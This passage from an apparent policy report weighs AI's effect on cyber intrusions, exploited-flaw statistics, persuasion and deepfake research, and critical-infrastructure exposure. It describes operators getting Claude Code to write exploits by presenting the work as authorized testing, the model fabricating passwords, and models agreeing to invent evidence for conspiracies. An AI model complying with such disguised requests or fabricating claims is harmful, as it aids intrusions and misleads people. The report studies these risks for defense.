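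### Intrusions that used AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing authorized security testing. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data.

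Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at a few decision points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators couldn't trust its output without checking it.

This is strong evidence that attackers can delegate much of an intrusion to AI, which bears on Chismon's argument about delegation. It is weak evidence of how much they gain by doing so, because AI's share of the work doesn't measure its effect on success, and nobody knows how many of the 30 organizations the same group would have entered without AI. Anthropic could also see only what happened on its own service, and outsiders had few technical details to check.

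The 2026 campaign against FortiGate firewalls took much less skill. Amazon's security researchers described it that February in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*. A Russian-speaking attacker who wanted money used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The firewalls had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second login step, so the attacker got in without exploiting any flaw in the product. When the attacker met a better-protected network, they moved on to an easier one.

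The two campaigns differ in almost every cell of the map. The espionage group targeted particular victims and used AI to save expert labor, while the FortiGate attacker would take any victim and used AI to make up for missing expertise. A second login step would have stopped much of the FortiGate campaign, but probably not the espionage group, which had other ways in.

Evidence from the last months of 2026 is thinner. In early December, The Jakarta Post reported that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The report doesn't specify what AI contributed or whether the attackers got in. It suggests that governments now expect and look for AI in attacks, which could by itself raise the number of incidents labeled AI-assisted.

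### Counting exploited flaws

Individual campaigns can't show a trend, so analysts often use *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells this kind of data. The report compares newly public flaws with those attackers are known to have used. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published flaws grew by 45%.

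The list also shows where attackers concentrate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, 163 of the 495 flaws were in software for managing websites, 68 were in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, and 28 were in AI products. Attackers used flaws in one of these AI products, LangFlow, to steal passwords and try to move further into the network. A hospital that installs AI software to defend itself may therefore be giving attackers another way in.

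Press accounts also reported that the median time to exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80. The 80-day median covers only the 495 flaws with known exploitation, half of which had evidence of exploitation within 80 days of publication. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, took it to mean that attackers exploit half of all flaws within 80 days, but most flaws never have any known exploitation.

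The lower median also doesn't prove that attackers sped up. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%. About 200 flaws reached the list within 31 days of publication, close to the 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, which also appear to be half-year figures. Roughly 30% of the 495 flaws had been public for over a year before anyone recorded an attack, and a change in the number of these older flaws can move the median by itself. For example, if attackers first exploit five flaws 10, 50, 120, 400 and 900 days after publication, the median is 120 days. If they had ignored the two oldest flaws, the median would be 50 days, even though they exploited the other three no sooner.

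In the most widely quoted count, attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%. The flaws come from a list kept by researchers at Berkeley and from Garrity's list of flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck compares the 1.3% with an overall rate of 1.4% and sees no sign that attackers are more likely to exploit flaws found with AI.

But the two percentages measure different things. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly added to the exploited list, whatever their age, divided by the number newly published, which works out at about 35,000. A rate for recent flaws would be closer to 200 divided by 35,000, or 0.6%. AI-found flaws would then appear twice as likely to be exploited, but that comparison is biased the other way, because ordinary flaws had only 31 days to be exploited, while AI-found flaws had however long they had been public. The AI figure also rests on just 14 cases,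 so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%. A fair comparison would follow flaws of similar severity, published in the same month, for the same length of time.

A more basic limit is that the 14 cases come from lists of flaws for which somebody publicly credited AI, usually a researcher or company trying to get them fixed. If a gang finds a flaw with AI and keeps quiet, the lists don't record it as an AI discovery, even if victims later notice the attack. The 1.3% therefore measures the danger from defenders' discoveries and leaves out attackers' own use of AI.

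### Why exploitation could lag behind discovery

Several explanations fit a surge in published flaws alongside a small rise in exploited ones, and they differ in their predictions and policy implications.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Attackers already have more usable flaws than they have time for | The number of exploited flaws stays flat, but victims per flaw rise as AI saves attackers time |
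| Detection lags behind exploitation | Exploited flaws from early 2026 keep accumulating faster than those from earlier years did at the same age |
| Publication lags behind discovery | Exploitation jumps soon after companies release details they had been holding back |
| The additional flaws are less useful to attackers | The gap shrinks when analysts count only severe flaws in software that faces the internet |
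| Defenders fix the flaws first | Flaws patched quickly after an AI search suffer fewer attacks than similar flaws patched slowly |

The first explanation fits the FortiGate campaign especially well. Its more than 600 break-ins added nothing to any list of exploited flaws, because the attacker used weak passwords. VulnCheck counts a flaw once whether attackers use it against one machine or 100,000, so its list could stay flat through a large rise in damage. The near-constant number of flaws exploited within a month is also consistent with attackers' time being the limit. Testing this properly requires counts of victims, perhaps from insurers or companies that clean up after attacks.

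Detection lag certainly plays some part. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and these recorded exploitation of only 61 of the 495 flaws. For the rest it relied on other organizations, and 79 sources were the first to report an attack. Flaws published in 2024 have also had two years for late evidence to arrive. If flaws from 2026 already match them after a few months, the 2026 total may end up higher. Checking the same flaws again in mid-2027 would settle much of this.

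Delayed publication may explain why VulnCheck found that only one of the 126 published flaws from Glasswing had been exploited, but it can't explain the gap between the 45% and the 10%, which concerns flaws that are already public. By July 2026, Anthropic had let more than 150 findings pass their disclosure deadlines without publishing details. This temporarily protects users of unpatched software, but it also means that the low exploitation figure is partly due to details being withheld, which won't last.

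Totals are a poor guide to how useful the new flaws are. The maintainers' lower severity ratings suggest that many AI findings are minor. Changes in record-keeping also affect the totals. The number of exploited flaws rose sharply from 2024, about when several security companies began assigning many more official identifiers to flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a program for building websites.

VulnCheck leans toward the last explanation, arguing that giving defenders advanced models is for now more likely to help them than to help attackers. The data are consistent with that, but they don't show whether a flaw went unexploited because defenders fixed it in time or because attackers never wanted it. If attackers are limited mainly by their time, the danger comes from AI that saves them labor, and restricting bug-finding models would not address it.

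### Does the balance ever change much?

Some people expect AI to leave the balance roughly where it was. Economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok's 2023 essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* argues that even very large advances in technology have had little lasting effect on the balance, because both sides adopt the technology and adjust to each other. VulnCheck's count of early exploitation is some evidence for this view, since it stayed steady while models went from barely completing beginner-level tasks to taking over a practice network.

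However, the number of attacks can stay steady while the balance changes. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million a year on security and suffers one break-in. Two years later it needs to spend $2 million to keep the number at one, while the attackers spend the same as before. The number of break-ins has not changed, but defense has become twice as expensive, which is a shift in the balance by Lynn-Jones's definition. The choice of measure also matters. The number of newly exploited flaws for every 100 newly published ones fell by about half, from 2.7 in late 2023 to 1.4 in early 2026. This drop could reflect better defense, more minor flaws or the new WordPress identifiers.

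The military record is less reassuring than a long-run average makes it seem. The armies of 1914 eventually adapted to trench warfare, but they went to war with the wrong idea of the balance between offense and defense. Someone planning hospital security for the next three years has to get through the adjustment period, and a century-long average is little help in estimating how bad that could be.

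Past stability also came partly from defenders' effort. Software companies shipped automatic updates and organizations bought firewalls because attacks were getting worse. That stability is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will make defense hopeless everywhere, but it doesn't mean defenders can skip the work that helped maintain it.

Speed is the strongest reason to expect a rougher transition this time. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI can build another test, but a hospital would have to replace its weak passwords, old servers and untested backups, which it may have planned to do over several years.

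## Does AI help deceivers more than those who counter them?

The attacks in the previous section exploited computers and passwords, but deception exploits people, whose weaknesses can't be fixed with a software patch. A deceiver may want a payment, a vote or just confusion. Corsi and colleagues' disinformation table lists uses of AI for both sides without weighing them against each other. Weighing them is easier if we divide the work into producing false content, distributing it, persuading whoever sees it, and, for defenders, detecting it.

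False content changes opinions only if it gets through every stage:

people persuaded = items × readers per item × share of readers persuaded

Suppose a propagandist publishes 1,000 false articles, 20 people read each one, and one reading in 1,000 changes somebody's mind (these figures are invented), so 20 people change their minds. With AI, the propagandist publishes 10,000 articles for the same money. If the audience has no more time to read than before, each article gets two readers, and still only 20 people change their minds.

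### Producing and distributing falsehoods

AI has made false content cheaper to produce, but deceivers were slower to adopt it than many people feared. Some of the best data come from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write short corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had received such notes. Based on the notes' text, 7.3% of the posts contained AI-generated content.

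The real share was probably higher, because note writers can often recognize a fake picture but can rarely tell whether AI wrote a paragraph. The share has presumably also grown since January 2025. Still, more than nine in ten of these posts apparently misled people without obvious help from AI.

Drolsbach and colleagues found that misleading AI-generated posts received 12% more views, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes than other misleading posts, after allowing for topic, account size and other differences. But the AI-generated posts were also less believable and nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment. Some people may have shared them as jokes, so the extra engagement is weak evidence of extra deception.

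AI saves much less on distribution than on production. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching them, costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. The estimate comes from simulations and predates the models of 2026. It also applies only while enough people are willing to talk to a chatbot about politics, and the paper concludes that traditional campaigning is much easier to scale.

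### How persuasive is AI?

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. They then compare the change with the change in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 19 AI models changed the opinions of 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by about 12 points. Conversations were more persuasive than single messages (41% more for GPT-4o), and over a third of the effect remained a month later.

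The same experiments tested what makes a model persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added only 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about the user added 0.4. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The team also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen replies. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could run a model of that size on a laptop, so restricting access to the most advanced models would not remove this ability.

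*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table shows the results for political opinions, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
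|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. 43 of them spent two four-hour coaching sessions practicing against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place.

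AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When AI was limited to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the conditions, persuaders who made more claims had more effect, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Whether people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

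These conditions favored AI slightly. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, whereas a real propaganda office would have ready-made arguments. The participants were also unusually patient, since they were paid and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone who wants to swing an election would therefore have to reach voters shortly before they vote, or keep reaching them.

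Changing what people do seems to be a different problem from changing what they think. In the last of the four experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants, in which people were asked to sign real petitions. Talking to AI raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one and 20 in the other.

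But of eight strategies, giving facts about the issue changed opinions most and produced the fewest signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A deceiver could therefore do harm without changing anyone's mind, by getting people who already believe a falsehood to act on it, and experiments that measure only opinions would not detect this.

### The same ability can correct or mislead

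AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 2,193 American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence that it was true. In the first experiment, a conversation with AI lowered average confidence from 80.5 to 69.6 out of 100. In the second, confidence fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for people who talked with AI about something unrelated.

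They then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did halving the length of its replies. Forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned argument cut the effect to 3.8 points. A single tailored message still lowered confidence by 11.8 points. This is encouraging for defenders, because it's easier to get someone to read one message than to hold a conversation.

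AI can persuade people to believe or doubt a conspiracy theory by giving them facts, or things that look like facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They told a version of GPT-4o without safeguards to argue for the theory with some people and against it with others. Belief rose by 13.6 points in the first group and fell by 12.1 in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results. People can't check dozens of claims during a conversation, so a plausible invention can persuade them about as well as a true statement.

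Three of their other results favor the defender:

- When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk them hardly changed.
- People who had been misled and then talked to an AI that corrected the false claims ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.
- Debunking greatly reduced people's willingness to post in favor of the theory, while promoting it had little effect on what they were willing to post.

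These findings have limits. The accurate-arguments rule works only if whoever runs the model chooses to apply it, which a deceiver wouldn't do. Even under the rule, the model could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. The correction came immediately and reached everyone in the misled group, which rarely happens outside an experiment. The posts were only drafts, because asking people to publish conspiracy theories would have been unethical.

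Developers can build something like the rule into the model. When Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracies and allowed them to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of conversations, and belief in the conspiracies fell. The other three (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) complied in 88 to 97%. A deceiver needs only one model that complies, so one developer's restraint protects its own users much better than it protects the public.

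With equally good AI on both sides, deceivers and those who counter them look about equally persuasive, though accurate content has a modest advantage when people decide what to share. In practice, the result depends on which side people actually talk to, and someone confident that a conspiracy theory is true has little reason to look for a debunker.

### Can detectors catch the fakes?

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that AI has generated or altered to look or sound real. Detectors do well in laboratory tests but much worse on deepfakes that people circulate. Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item, so guessing would score 50%.

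*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on material from social media and from users of a detection service, covering 88 websites and 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. A fall of that size would leave a detector that was nearly perfect in the laboratory close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents its own detector, notes that none reached 90% accuracy.

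Ordinary file handling can also make a fake harder to detect. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, created over 500,000 deepfake images and found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60%. Compressing an image as a JPEG, which many websites do automatically, could make detection significantly worse.

Some of the gap comes from badly tuned detectors. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, adjusted the settings of a simple open-source method and raised its accuracy on the 2024 material from about 63% to 81%, close to the best commercial tool's 82%. Defenders can therefore catch up on known kinds of fake with little effort. But these deepfakes date from 2024, and anyone making new ones can test them against a public detector before releasing them.

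Even a good detector has trouble when fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of the items on a platform are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but also raises a false alarm on 5% of genuine items. Out of 10,000 items, 100 are fake and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged items, or about 15%, are fake. In general, if b is the share of items that are fake, d the share of fakes caught and f the false-alarm rate:

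share of flagged items that are fake = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

| Items that are fake | Fakes caught | False alarms | Flagged items that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% |

If a platform deleted everything this detector flagged, most of the deleted posts would be genuine. The detector is more useful, as the last row shows, for checking items that users have already reported or a newsroom already doubts. Those items are much more likely to be fake, so a warning about one of them is more likely to be correct. Reducing false alarms also helps far more than catching the last few fakes.

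False alarms can also help a politician who is caught on a genuine recording and claims that it's a deepfake, because even one detector's mistaken verdict would support the claim. AI currently favors the deceiver at the detection stage, though defenders do much better when they check a few suspicious items carefully than when they screen everything.

### Fraud, where one success pays

Fraud can succeed with a single victim, while propaganda has to reach thousands of people. Fraudsters also message their targets directly, so they don't compete for an audience in the way propagandists do. AI's persuasive effect fades, but this doesn't protect victims, because the effect only has to last until they send the money.

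Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or payments. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, 54% of those who received a personalized email written entirely by AI clicked its link. The share was the same for emails written by human experts and 12% for a generic scam email. The sample was small, and clicking a link is only the first step toward a loss, but the experiment shows that AI can do the research that used to make personalized phishing slow.

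Voice cloning copies someone's voice from a recording, so a caller can pose as a relative in trouble or a manager with an urgent invoice. Scammers can also fake video. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes.

Lower costs also change who is worth attacking. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, v the amount stolen and c the cost of trying, then:

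expected profit per attempt = pv − c

Suppose one scam call in 2,000 succeeds and yields $2,000, so the average call brings in $1 (invented figures). The scam loses money if a human caller costs $3 per call, but makes an average of 90 cents per call if an AI caller costs 10 cents. People whose savings were too small to interest a professional fraudster become profitable targets, even if AI is no more convincing than a person.

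The most dependable defenses work without anyone having to judge whether a voice is real. A hospital's finance office can require staff to call the supplier back on a number already on file before changing any bank details, and require a second person to approve large payments. A family can agree on a password. These checks work equally well however good the voice clone is. They fail when staff skip them under pressure, or when the thief already controls the phone or email account that staff use to check. Banks can also delay unusual transfers, since a victim who has an hour to think may call the relative who supposedly asked for the money.

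AI probably favors attackers more in fraud than in political persuasion. But much of the advantage in fraud depends on organizations sending money on the basis of one convincing message, a practice they can change without new technology.

### Labels, enforcement and crowd notes

*Provenance labels* record where a file came from. Under the C2PA standard, for example, a camera or an AI program attaches a signed record of how it made an image. But a screenshot doesn't keep the record, and many AI programs never add one, so a missing label doesn't show whether an image is real. Platforms may also ignore labels. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters uploaded a labeled AI video to eight social networks, and only one told users that the video was not real.

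Labeling a message as AI-generated may not protect people even when they see the label. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Provenance seems more useful for proving that something is genuine than for flagging AI-generated content. A broadcaster that signs all its footage gives viewers a way to check a disputed clip, and it has a strong incentive to keep the signature intact.

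*Enforcement* means that platforms and AI companies close deceivers' accounts. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models, and rated none of them above 2 on a six-level scale of how far operations spread. This fits the view that distribution is the bottleneck. But OpenAI could see only its own customers, and the operations it caught may have been the clumsier ones. An operator who loses an account can move to another provider or to an open-weight model. AI can also make networks of fake accounts harder to find, because platforms often detect them by their identical text and AI can word each account's posts differently.

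*Crowd-written notes* have the best evidence. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts on X from spring 2023 that had a proposed note. It compared posts that received a public note with a weighted average of similar posts that did not. Notes reduced reposts by 46% after they appeared, but by only 12% over a post's whole life, because most of the spreading had already happened. Only 17% of the posts got a public note. If those posts were typical, notes prevented about 2% of all reposts in the sample.

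Other evidence is mixed. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one analysis in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% and a later one, by the same researchers, that found no effect on engagement. Slaughter and colleagues' method seems better suited to the question than a simple before-and-after comparison because it tracks each post's growth. Still, the true effect could well differ from their estimate.

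Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write Community Notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes one such program, which published 1,614 notes over three months. Raters from across the political spectrum judged them more favorably than human notes on the same posts. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that runs X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes reaching the public each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived. Other changes during that year may have contributed to the rise.

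People still decide which notes appear, and their time now limits how many do. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X can show it, and Miller and colleagues report that over half of the notes still waiting for a verdict have fewer than ten. Software maintainers ran into the same problem when AI found flaws faster than volunteers could approve patches. Letting AI do the rating would remove the delay, but also the human agreement that gives a note its credibility. Deceivers could also attack the rating process by signing up fake accounts as raters.

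### Are fears of AI misinformation overstated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown. They expect more false content to have little effect, because most people see little misinformation and those who consume a lot of it already have plenty. They also argue that better-made fakes add little, since a genuine photograph with a false caption works well enough, and that personalized messages are less persuasive than people assume and still have to reach their targets. If they are right, the amount of AI-generated falsehood will grow, but people will give about the same share of their attention to falsehood as before.

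The opposing warning concerns AI *swarms*, which *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes as groups of cooperating AI agents that imitate human social behavior and adapt. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, uses a narrower definition that requires the agents to keep lasting identities or roles, share information, adjust to how people respond and work toward a common goal with some autonomy. Fake personas that people direct don't qualify, even if AI writes every post.

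If the warning is right, fake accounts will become established members of online communities and make fringe opinions look popular. They will also be hard to find, because each account will write differently and have its own history. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* says that the components are emerging but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

The evidence so far fits Simon, Altay and Mercier better. AI accounted for a small share of noted posts up to January 2025. Personalization added less than half a point to AI's effect on opinion, and most of that effect faded within months. Their claim about quality looks weaker than it did in 2023, because AI now persuades better than champion debaters, though only when people are willing to stay for the whole conversation.

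Their optimism depends on attention staying hard to get, and a swarm would make it easier to get. An agent that has spent six months chatting about football in a local group doesn't have to buy an audience for its views on an election. It can also return to the same people repeatedly, which might stop the effect from fading. Researchers haven't yet tested repeated conversations properly. Counting AI-generated posts won't settle the dispute, since both sides expect the number to rise. Platforms could help by measuring how much of what people read comes from accounts that later prove to be fake, and whether that share is growing.

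### Where defenses are weakest

*Private messaging* looks like the largest gap in defenses. Nobody can attach a public note to a private WhatsApp message, and a platform that can't read encrypted messages can't run a detector on them. Fraudsters use these channels, and so do political campaigns in countries such as India and Brazil. Some defenses still work there, such as call-back rules and chatbots that people can forward doubtful messages to, but they depend on the recipient becoming suspicious first.

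Defenses are also weaker in *smaller languages*. English accounted for half of the posts with notes that Drolsbach and colleagues studied, German for under 3%, and many languages for only a handful. These shares partly reflect who uses X, so they don't directly measure protection. But a note needs enough raters who can read it and have differing views, while an AI model can write falsehoods in the same language without a local team. The persuasion trials took place in Britain and the United States, so they are weak evidence of how well AI persuades or corrects people elsewhere.

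A shortage of local news probably makes this worse, although the evidence is indirect. X's largest AI note writer doesn't propose a note when it can't find adequate sources. A deceiver can invent details about a town council meeting that no reporter covered, and the program may then have nothing to cite against the false story.

*Moments of crisis* combine several of these weaknesses. In the hours after an attack or a disaster, reliable facts are scarce and rumors spread before notes appear. Persuasion that would fade in six months can still affect a vote the next day. Defenders can respond fairly quickly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes a trial of AI debunking that began in July 2024, about three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally. But a rumor can spread across a country in an afternoon. Election officials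 and emergency services could shorten the delay by setting up signed channels for announcements in advance, agreeing on contacts at the platforms and having staff available at night to check suspicious recordings.

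## Where are critical services most exposed?

Critical services are the ones people can't do without for long, such as drinking water, electricity, heat and emergency care. Many of the organizations that run them are small and poorly defended, so the same simple attack works against many of them. Many also rely on the same software, cloud service or contractor, and a failure there can stop several organizations at once, even well-defended ones.

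### Small operators

The United States has 152,000 public water systems, and experts in CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* think these systems often lack defenses. In July 2026, attackers targeted water systems' *programmable logic controllers* (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and chemical dosing. They targeted about 30 systems in Minnesota between a Sunday night and the next morning, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states* (Lyngaas, 2026). Utilities in at least seven states soon reported disruptions.

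The attackers looked for programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that anyone could reach over the internet, then changed the passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer see or control their equipment. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) lists pressure loss and flooding among the effects. One Minnesota treatment plant went offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported that some utilities told customers to boil their water and some had to run their systems by hand for a sustained period. Lyngaas's report at the end of July mentioned no contamination.

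CISA knew of more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in a single month. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers usually got in through a programmable logic controller (PLC) connected directly to a cellular modem. The targeted systems are a tiny share of the 152,000 water systems, but the count includes only attacks CISA observed and can't be used to infer how many other controllers are reachable.

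Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI, as Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) points out. A better bug-finding model would have helped neither side much, because the attackers used open connections rather than newly discovered flaws. Attackers also don't need AI to search for targets. The security company Cato Networks counted over 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices in three months of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The requests went to 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. Attempts to change data were much rarer and came from a single machine.

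Local governments run many water systems and must also protect their own offices. In July 2025 the city of St. Paul, Minnesota, shut down its computer network after a cyberattack, and the governor sent in the National Guard's cyber specialists.

### Shared suppliers

Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 hospitals has a 2% chance per year of losing its laboratory to a cyberattack. If the attacks are independent, two hospitals a year lose their laboratories on average, and they can send blood samples to a neighbor. Now suppose one company runs all 100 laboratories and has the same 2% chance of being disabled. The average is still two hospitals a year, but now all 100 lose their laboratories at once, on average one year in 50. The standard deviation rises from 1.4 hospitals to 14. A specialist company may be better defended than the hospitals were, which would lower the average, but if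 an attack does succeed, no hospital can send its samples to a neighbor.

This happened on a small scale in London in June 2024, when ransomware disrupted Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several large hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments, and one later found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

The shared component can also be an open-source library, such as Log4j, which thousands of programs use to record events. When researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j in December 2021, many organizations didn't know which of their products contained the library. Identity services, which check logins for many organizations, carry a similar risk because an intruder who controls one can pose as any of its users.

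The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 did this kind of damage without an attacker. CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its security software. The software looked for a 21st value where there were only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, which tend to buy such software. Customers who had chosen to run an older version as a precaution still received the file, because that setting didn't cover files of that type.

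Withdrawing the file didn't fix most of the crashed computers. Technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If that takes 15 minutes per machine, ten technicians at a hospital would need 50 hours of nonstop work to fix 2,000 machines. AI might have caught the mistake before release, but sending the file to a few thousand computers first and waiting an hour would also have caught it.

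Contractors often link small operators to shared suppliers. FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) warns that third parties had given several victims similar network setups, which may let attackers repeat a successful attack on those third parties' other customers. A contractor could also develop a fix once and apply it at every customer, if the customers pay for the visits.

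### Why industrial equipment is slow to repair

A power plant may keep a controller for 20 years, sometimes longer than the maker supports it, while an office replaces its laptops every few years. Installing a patch often means stopping the process, so operators wait for a planned shutdown. If the controller protects people or machinery, engineers first have to check that the new software still trips the turbine or closes the valve when it should. Many substations and pumping stations have no staff, so somebody has to drive there to install the patch.

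Let T be the time between planned shutdowns and L the time that testing and approval take, with L shorter than T. For a patch that arrives at a random moment:

average wait = T/2 + L

With one shutdown a year and two months of testing, the average wait is eight months. If AI cut the testing to two weeks, the wait would fall to six and a half months. A second shutdown each year would cut the wait to five months without AI, though the plant would lose production.

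Faster vulnerability discovery is therefore much less useful to a power plant than to a browser maker. In the ten-flaw model, p (the share of discovered flaws that defenders patch in time) is low for the plant, so further discoveries may mostly help attackers. Discovery is still valuable before equipment ships, because removing a flaw from a new controller can protect a plant for 20 years. It also helps when operators can block attacks on the flaw without changing the controller, for example by closing off the network port an attacker would use.

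Settings can matter more than patches. In December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, most of which used controllers made by Hitachi. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a Polish national team that handles cyber incidents, explains that the attackers logged in with a default password and uploaded damaged software that made the controllers restart endlessly. Newer versions of the controllers' software could check that an update was genuine, but none of the farms that had this feature had switched it on. The feature also had a flaw, and none of the farms had installed the later version that fixed it.

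### An attack on a heat plant, step by step

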